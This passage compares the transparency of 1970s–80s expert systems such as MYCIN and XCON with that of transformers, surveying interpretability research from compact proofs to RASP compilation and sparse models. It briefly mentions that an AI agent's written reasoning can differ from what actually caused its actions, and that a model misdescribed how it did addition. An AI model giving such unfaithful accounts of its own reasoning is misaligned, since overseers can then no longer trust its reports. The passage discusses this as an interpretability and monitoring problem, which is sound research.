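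In practice the exact values mattered little. Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this in 1979 by rounding every factor to a coarser scale and rerunning ten meningitis cases. With only the values 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 (and their negatives), the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the treatment in one. With 0, ½ and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The treatment probably changed less often than the list because one drug often covers many organisms. The theoretical faults would matter more in a field where the program had to name a single best diagnosis.

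### A blinded test of the advice

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded evaluation, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

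Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the specialist's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Source of the prescriptions | Share of 80 ratings that were acceptable | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases that left a treatable cause uncovered |
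|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, 52, but the best faculty specialist received 50. This is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but ten cases are too few to show that it did better. The judges also disagreed with each other, which partly explains why only 65% of MYCIN's ratings were acceptable. In one case, MYCIN and four judges prescribed penicillin, but the other four judges rejected this because they would have added a second drug. Like MYCIN, the doctors who treated the patients missed no treatable cause, but they often prescribed several drugs where one or none would have been enough.

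The study tested only prescriptions written from summaries, so it did not show whether doctors would accept the program in a hospital or whether its explanations helped them. Clancey put the explanations to a harder test when he tried to teach with them.

### What the rules left out

Clancey's program GUIDON was meant to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, Clancey describes how little the explanations could help a student. Reusing the rules had looked simple because they came from experts and were available in English.

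Part of the trouble was the order of the conditions. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis if the following hold:

1. The patient has meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of these conditions doesn't change the rule's logic, but it affects what the program asks, because the engine checks them from first to last and asks questions as it goes. Age comes before alcoholism, so this rule never makes the program ask whether a small child drinks. The program also settles the general diagnosis before the specific one, since meningitis comes before its bacterial form. The authors built a diagnostic strategy into this order, but nothing in the rule identifies it as a strategy, and WHY prints the conditions without explaining their order.

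The order of the rules was usually arbitrary. The engine tried rules for the same goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them in. It could therefore ask about alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543) for no medical reason. A student watching the questions couldn't tell which parts of the sequence to imitate.

The medical reasons were missing too. One rule advises against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and can permanently discolour the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. A doctor who knows the reason might still prescribe the drug to a child whose infection could be fatal, but the rule contains no information about when to make an exception. Another rule infers three likely bacteria directly from a low white blood cell count. It omits the intermediate idea that a weakened immune system allows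 bacteria already living in the body to cause infection. The knowledge base also lacks the basic fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively, because experience had let them skip the intermediate steps. Clancey also doubted that writing all those steps into the rules would improve diagnosis, since a doctor usually can't observe how an organism entered the body and often infers it from the diagnosis. Explaining a rule can therefore take different knowledge from using it.

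Clancey's solution was to store the different kinds of knowledge separately. NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN, had general strategy rules, such as pursuing unusual causes if there are any, and a separate classification of diseases for those rules to search. Sorting the old rules into this form took many hours with the people who wrote them. By then, the purpose of a condition was often unclear from its text. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), Clancey later took the more modest view that justifications record why someone wrote a rule and help others improve it, but don't prove it correct.

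### Recording the reasons in advance

William Swartout met the same problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of a heart drug. An English translation of its code could tell a doctor what the program did but not why that was reasonable. Swartout argued in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that the code lacked these reasons because programmers need them only while writing the program, and the finished code works without them. Programmers could store ready-made explanations next to the code, but nothing would ensure that the explanations still matched the code after it changed.

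*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that wrote a medical advisory program and recorded how it wrote it. Its developers supplied medical facts and general principles of treatment. The facts included that too much digitalis can cause dangerous heart rhythms and that high blood calcium makes the heart more prone to them. One principle was to check for conditions that make a drug's side effects more likely and reduce the dose if any are found. From these, the system produced code that checked the patient's calcium level. If a doctor asked why the program wanted to know the level, the system could use the record to explain the cause and effect behind the question.

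This made the reasons part of the process that built the program, but someone still had to write down the medical facts and principles. The method also couldn't recover the unrecorded reasons behind existing rules, such as those in MYCIN.

### Thousands of rules at Digital

R1, later known as XCON, shows what happened when a rule base became much larger. John McDermott developed it for Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers chose their own combinations of computer parts, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes how the program checked an order, added or replaced parts where necessary, and drew diagrams of how the roughly 90 components fitted together. Digital's manufacturing staff used it regularly from January 1980. R1 worked forwards from the order. At each step its rules determined the next action from the partly completed configuration, so it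 rarely had to try alternatives.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from Digital, that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year, and says the most serious drawback of the rules was the effort of keeping them current, consistent and valid.

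The rules' effects on each other were harder to understand than any single rule. In a forward-chaining system of this kind, several rules can match the same situation, and the engine has to choose between them, for instance by preferring the one with more conditions. Suppose an old rule puts any disk controller in the next free slot, and someone adds a rule with an extra condition for one new model. The engine will now apply the new rule whenever that model appears. If the new rule uses a different slot, later rules written for the old layout may no longer match, even though nobody has edited them. A maintainer can understand both rules and still not know how the addition will affect an order. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands traced a conclusion after the engine had reached it, but a maintainer needs to predict how a change will affect all future orders.

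Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". Like NEOMYCIN, it was meant to write down the strategy that developers had previously hidden in the conditions of rules. RIME divides the task into problem areas and has the program go through explicit steps in each, such as proposing actions, choosing one and carrying it out. A developer therefore has to say which area and step a new rule belongs to. When Soloway and colleagues assessed the change in 1987, Digital was rewriting XCON in RIME even though the old version still configured computers satisfactorily.

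## How does a transformer's opacity compare with that of an expert system?

A transformer's developers can read every weight, just as XCON's maintainers could read every rule, but they usually have a harder time understanding their system, and how much harder depends on what they want to know about it.

### Five questions for both systems

| Question | Expert system (MYCIN, R1/XCON) | Transformer |
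|---|---|---|
| Why this answer? | Exact record of the rules used | Approximate graph, for some prompts |
| What would have changed it? | Read the conditions, then rerun | Rerun with a different input |
| What does it know about a subject? | Search the rules for the term | No complete list |
| Where is the justification? | Mostly in the experts' heads | In the training text, with no link back to it |
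| How does one correct an error? | Edit a rule and retest | Change the weights and retest |

MYCIN's record of the rules it had run shows exactly how it reached a conclusion. For a transformer, attribution graphs often fail, and the model's own account can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was of how it did addition. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in AI agents, which take a series of actions such as calls to other programs. An agent's written reasoning can differ from what caused its behaviour, so the paper recommends checking it against the log of the agent's actions. The log is exact, like MYCIN's record, and helps to locate the step that went wrong, but it doesn't explain why the model chose that step.

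Anyone can find out what would have changed either system's answer by altering the input and running the system again, but predicting the result is harder. Someone reading rule 37 can see that it won't apply to an infection caught in hospital, though other rules might still support the same conclusion. For transformers, interpretability tools didn't help an AI agent predict which edits to a prompt would remove a mistake.

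Establishing what a component inside a transformer does takes repeated experiments. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculate the minimum number. Suppose a researcher claims that replacing the outputs of certain attention heads with those from another prompt gives that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. If the researcher accepts a risk α of asserting a false claim, the average number of interventions must be at least

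$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*},$$

where $D^*$ measures how well one intervention distinguishes the real network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α at 5%, the minimum is about 42 interventions if the true rate is 99%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. In their experiments, the median cost was within a factor of 20 of the minimum. In ten training runs of one language model, copies with similar accuracy used one, two or at least three heads for the same task, so a result for one copy may not hold for another. Checking whether MYCIN used rule 37 takes one look at the record.

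An expert system's knowledge is also much easier to inspect than a transformer's. Searching MYCIN's rules for "streptococcus" finds every rule that mentions it, and a search can also show that the rules lack a fact, such as that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A transformer can answer questions on far more subjects, but no probe, lens or dictionary of features can show that it lacks a piece of knowledge.

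Neither kind of system is good at justifying its advice. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children left out the reason, which is that the drug damages their teeth. A current language model can give that reason because its training text includes it, but the explanation may have no connection to whatever makes the model advise against the drug. XPLAIN did better than both because it recorded the medical principle behind each piece of code it wrote.

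Correcting an error is risky in both expert systems and transformers. The person maintaining an expert system can at least list the other rules that mention the same term. In a transformer, a fact may affect the output through several routes, and the neurons on one route may also help the model recall related facts. An edit can therefore leave the error intact on another route and damage the model's recall of related facts.

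### Opaque to whom, and in what respect?

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits both systems here. MYCIN was less opaque to Clancey than to a student using GUIDON, and the modular addition network became less opaque once Nanda and colleagues had worked out the trigonometry it uses. Whether a large transformer is essentially opaque depends on which of its elements matter for knowledge. Nobody can take in 405 billion weights, but an explanation of one answer may not need them all.

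Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things a person might know:

- **The algorithm.** Which high-level procedure does the program follow?
- **The code.** How do the written instructions carry out that procedure?
- **The run.** What happened on this occasion, with this input and hardware?

MYCIN's developers knew a good deal about all three, though the algorithm was less clear because the diagnostic strategy was hidden in the order of the conditions in its rules. Creel also discusses kludges, local fixes that make a program work for no principled reason. The small certainty factors that MYCIN's team adjusted until the program behaved better seem to fit that description.

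A transformer's developers can log nearly everything about a run, and they know the training algorithm. Creel distinguishes that algorithm from the one that training produces, which developers mostly don't know and can't learn by reading the code. Publishing the code and logs would therefore not fill the main gap in what is known about the transformer.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers two tests that apply to the model itself. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to process one token, so a person doing one operation per second would take about 26,000 years.

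MYCIN does much better, but not perfectly. Lipton notes that a decision tree can be enormous while the path to any one answer stays short, and the same is true of a rule base. A doctor could follow one MYCIN consultation without keeping all 500 rules in mind. Nobody could keep all of XCON's rules in mind, and Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability has limits too. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or immune problems. A rule's effect can likewise depend on the other rules, as XCON's maintainers found.

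### Names, traces and size

Part of the difference is that an expert system's rules use terms people already understood. Doctors knew what "Gram-negative" meant before anyone put it in a rule. A transformer's neurons and features come from training, and researchers label them afterwards from the texts that activate them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) adds that readings of learned features usually come from a second network that only approximates the model. When Ladner and Althoff replaced words with synonyms, the most active features often changed. The second network doesn't account for all of this change, because the model's own predictions sometimes changed too.

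MYCIN's trace of its reasoning is both exact and readable, but a researcher studying a transformer usually has to choose between a full list of activations, which is exact but unreadable, and an attribution graph, which can be read but only approximates the computation.

If size alone explained the difference in opacity, a tiny network should be easy to understand. *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, provides a good test. One of its networks has 432 weights and picks the position of the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Working through one input by hand takes about 2,900 multiplications, perhaps a day's work with a calculator. MYCIN was larger by any reasonable count, since 500 rules with four conditions each would contain 2,000 conditions.

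ARC worked hard on this network but did not fully understand it. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. For example, one holds the largest number before the latest input, and another holds the amount by which the latest input raises that maximum. They used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones. The largest network they believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

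ARC's standard is strict, however. An analysis must estimate the network's accuracy from its structure at least as well as running it on random inputs would, for the same amount of computing. Nobody could have derived the quality of MYCIN's prescriptions from its rules in this way either, and the team had to ask specialists to rate the prescriptions. The 432-weight network is also recurrent, not a transformer, but the one-layer transformer for modular addition took detailed mathematical work to understand as well. Size alone can't explain why such small networks are hard to understand, though it does explain why a person still couldn't follow a large network if every unit were labelled.

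### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

People can think they understand a network when they don't, so it helps to measure understanding without relying on their judgement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

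"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. The head gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 30 gets about 12 times as much as 28.

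The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers, which requires no understanding of how the model works. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the model must answer 30 on the input 5, 9, 30, 12 if it answers 30 on every sequence that ends in 12, has 30 as its maximum and otherwise uses only one of the numbers 5 and 9, such as 5, 5, 30, 12 or 9, 9, 30, 12. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs rely more on the explanation of how the head works.

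| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| One of the shorter proofs | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about its structure. Without a trick that relies on knowing which parts of the calculation barely vary, the shortest proof in the table would guarantee only 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation.

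The guarantees fall because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. If a calculation contains 100 independent errors of 0.01 with random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound as a proof passes through several matrices, until the guarantee becomes useless. They consider this the main obstacle to short proofs. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or just that the proof can't rule out an unlucky combination of small errors.

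Even so, the measure can distinguish between explanations that look equally convincing. Two earlier teams had explained in conflicting ways how small networks combine permutations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) couldn't get a useful guarantee from either explanation. Their own, which combined elements of both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and verifying this took a third of the time needed to try every input. These networks have one hidden layer and no attention.

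*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, but researchers have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that describes many layers at once. The proof treats one feature as dominant at each neuron and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the dominant feature supplies only about 30% of the total, so the errors are large. The method gives useful guarantees for single MLP layers but not yet for a full model.

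ARC avoids the worst-case assumption by asking for a good estimate instead of a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output occurs only when three independent conditions all hold. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, finding the combined probability by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about 3 million samples.

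Expert systems allow much shorter proofs of some facts than transformers do. The order of the conditions in rule 535 is enough to prove that this rule never makes MYCIN ask whether a small child drinks. But proving that MYCIN as a whole never asks would require checking every other rule that uses alcoholism, and proving a similar claim about XCON could require checking thousands of rules.

### Do readable rules cost capability?

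The main argument that capable systems have to be opaque is that people can't write down much of what they know. Physicians struggled to justify rules they followed every day, and it took hundreds of rules to cover a small area of medicine. For translation or recognising faces, nobody has written rules that match what networks learn from examples. Lipton warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system able to match people on complex tasks, and that choosing a transparent model to win doctors' trust could conflict with improving health care.

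In contrast, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that a well-designed readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as they do for many high-stakes decisions. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether people would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Rudin also objects to explaining opaque models after the fact, because an explanation that was right in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it.

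Rudin's rules were learned from data, so they avoid the difficulty of interviewing experts. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests other readable models that can be learned from data, including decision trees made as small as possible and additive models, in which each input has its own curve that a person can inspect. Reading a model this way can reveal dangerous errors. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needed urgent care could have taken that treatment away from them.

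An accurate system also does little good if people don't use it, and Creel cites evidence that doctors distrust and fail to use diagnostic tools that give no reasons, even when the tools have reduced errors. This evidence and MYCIN's results against specialists make Rudin's case persuasive for decisions based on a modest number of named measurements.

An expert system's advantage in transparency is weaker for raw text, sound and images. A rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a doctor. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete with deep networks, which makes the linear models harder to interpret. A rule about the width of a tumour is readable, but if a neural network measures the tumour, the rule is only as transparent as that network.

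## Can a transformer be rewritten or trained as readable rules?

A language model with one attention layer and no MLPs is already close to a table of if-then rules. Each rule, called a skip-trigram, involves three tokens: if A appeared earlier and B is the current token, raise the score of C as the next token. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the rule may raise the score of "nes", because "K" and "nes" are the first two tokens of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Researchers extract these rules from the model by multiplying each head's matrices together, as described earlier.

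The head can't store every possible rule separately. It has one number for how strongly B attends to A and another for how much A raises C, so the effect of a rule is roughly a product:

$$\text{effect}(A,B,C) \approx f(A,B)\,g(A,C).$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table with a separate entry for every rule would need 125 trillion entries, while $f$ and $g$ have 2.5 billion each. Using fewer entries causes the mistakes mentioned earlier, such as "keep … in bay".

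The table also leaves out competition for attention. Suppose the only possible texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter. No set of skip-trigrams can get all four right by adding up separate effects for the first two letters, but two attention heads can. One head puts nearly all its weight on B if B is present, and otherwise attends to C (raising T) or D (raising F). The other puts nearly all its weight on A if A is present, and otherwise attends to C (raising F) or D (raising T). So each head's rule for C applies only when no letter that draws more attention appears in the text, a condition the table doesn't list.

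### Compiling a written program into weights

Turning a program into weights is easier than the reverse. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, much like an attention pattern. `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, and `selector_width` counts them. Calculations at a single position correspond to MLPs.

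Four lines are enough to sort a list of different numbers:

| Program | Result for 30, 10, 20 |
|---|---|
| `smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)` | Marks the smaller numbers for each number |
| `place = selector_width(smaller)` | 2, 0, 1 |
| `match = select(place, indices, ==)` | Finds the number that belongs in each place |
| `aggregate(match, tokens)` | 10, 20, 30 |

The program needs two attention layers because the second `select` uses the counts from the first. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

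*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It lists the values each variable can take, converts each operation into an attention head or MLP, and arranges these in layers. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them represent the input. An MLP uses one of the other two to mark whether the current token is "x". An attention head then averages these marks over the tokens so far and writes the fraction to the remaining dimension.

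Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers know in advance what a method should find. Sun and Toneva describe collections of 86 and 121 RASP programs for this purpose. But compiled models are unrealistically tidy. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress them into fewer dimensions, which removed unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. Sun and Toneva convert compiled models into ones whose weights look more like those produced by ordinary training.

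A transformer can run if-then rules like those in the expert system R1. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles a language inspired by production systems, which are programs made of such rules, into a transformer. But someone still has to write the program. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, because nobody knows how to write one in any programming language.

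### Training a transformer that converts to code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) used gradient descent to learn readable programs. They restricted a transformer so that they could always convert the trained network into Python. Its residual stream holds separate named variables. Each attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value, and a table specifies which query values match which key values. The head either copies the value from one matching position or counts the matches. Each MLP is a lookup table.

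Gradient descent can't directly make all-or-nothing choices, such as which variable a head reads. Each head therefore starts with a mixture of the options, and training gradually narrows the mixture to one.

The programs were more than 99% accurate on five of seven small algorithmic tasks. At labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, they had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. However, standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, and by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and a larger vocabulary. Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect program by hand for many tasks within the same restrictions, so the main difficulty was getting training to find it.

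Readable code can still be complicated. One sorting program ran to about 300 lines, not counting the table of weights that turns its variables into answers. It combined many hints instead of using the four-line method above. For example, one of its heads looked for a 1 when filling the early places and for a 4 when filling later ones.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained these models in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and found that the usual accuracy scores were misleading because earlier studies had scored each output token separately. On a task of ranking symbols by frequency, the best program got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

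Reading the code helped Lee and colleagues fix one program, which labels each symbol with the number of times it occurs. The program got every test example right, but given seven 4s, it answered six. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly but could not output that number, because no training example had needed it. They added examples with larger counts and retrained five copies. All five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols from a set of six.

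The ranking program was harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1 but answers 4, 4, 1. Without the count of 4s, the scores for second place are 15.9 for 3 and 15.8 for 4. The program correctly counts four 4s, but this count lowers the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so 4 also takes second place. A reader can follow every step and still not know why the count has those weights. MYCIN's readers had a similar problem with its certainty factors.

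### Extracting rules from ordinary networks

Researchers were already trying to extract rules from neural networks in the 1980s. In 1988, Stephen Gallant described "connectionist expert systems", in which a small trained network replaced the knowledge base. To justify a conclusion, the program looked for known facts that settled the answer whatever the unknown facts turned out to be, and presented them as the conditions of an if-then rule. The number of such rules can grow quickly. Suppose a neuron is active when at least 10 of its 20 yes-or-no inputs are on. Replacing that one-sentence description with rules that each list ten inputs that must be on would take 184,756 rules.

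*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) looks for rules in GPT-2 small. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features in the output of each attention head, then extends skip-trigrams from tokens to features. Under a typical rule, an output feature is active if one input feature appeared earlier and another is present at the current token. For instance, one first-layer feature is active at "then" when "If" came earlier.

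About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but features in later layers needed more rules, and those rules still described them less well. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it.

Many features also have exceptions. One feature is active at "com" after "://" in web addresses, unless "twitter" appears in the text, because "twitter" draws attention away from "://". More than a quarter of the first-layer features had such an exception, which someone reading only the texts that activate a feature would probably miss. Other features depend on counts, such as one that becomes more active when "games" occurs several times.

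Even for this small model, attention alone would take more than 29 million rules, compared with XCON's 6,200. This estimate assumes 100 rules per feature, and the model has 144 heads, for each of which Friedman and colleagues learned a dictionary of 2,048 features. After the first layer, the rules also refer to learned features, which someone has to interpret before anyone can read the rules.

A whole program would be easier to follow than millions of separate rules. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates a trained transformer into a version of RASP. The translation is exact if the model's normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones, but it creates a variable for every path through the network. For a model with 12 heads per layer, the program would start with two variables, one for tokens and one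 for positions, and have 27 after one layer, 352 after two and almost 50 trillion after 12.

Huang and colleagues therefore remove parts of the program that barely affect the output, and replace learned matrices with simple operations such as "key equals query". They accept the simplified program if it matches the model's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. For small models that still worked on inputs longer than those in training, they often recovered short programs, including one that copies text using an induction head and one that counts brackets.

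The method failed on models that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models compute in a more tangled way, which is plausible because a model that memorises separate answers for each length has no short program to recover. But the method's assumption about normalisation also tended to hold only in the models that handled longer inputs, so some of the failures may come from the method.

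### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler without requiring that it be convertible to code. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

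They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models whose weights are mostly nonzero) with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

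The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or "]]". One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability, even though the explanation came from a different model.

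The circuits are still hard to find without knowing the task. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The bracket circuit has 283 such connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models, so it may be possible to work without a task.

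The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping models interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

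They also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations, then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

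### Sparse attention in a larger model

Constraining one part of a network can move the complexity to another part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of SoLU, an activation function that makes individual neurons easier to interpret. The network can still pass superposed features through the normalisation step.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, constrained only attention, which let them start from models that others had already trained. They added a gate between every pair of positions in each head. The gate is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a closed gate blocks all information from position $j$ to position $i$. Further training then minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a limit τ:

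$$\min \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau .$$

In OLMo-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, only 0.44% of the attention connections remained in use. The loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and the model kept most of its performance on standard tests. In GPT-2, 0.22% remained, fewer than one connection per position in each head. Ordinary attention needs at least one connection per position, because its weights must sum to 1.

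Circuits for particular tasks shrank, with up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. Attribution graphs also became easier to explain, because fewer heads contributed to each link between features, and Draye and colleagues could identify those heads.

OLMo-7B is far larger than the models that researchers have converted to code or trained with sparse weights, but only its attention became simpler. Draye and colleagues' circuits treat each MLP as a single component, so they don't show whether the calculations inside the MLPs became easier or harder to read. No one has yet trained a model of this size whose computation a person can read entirely as rules.
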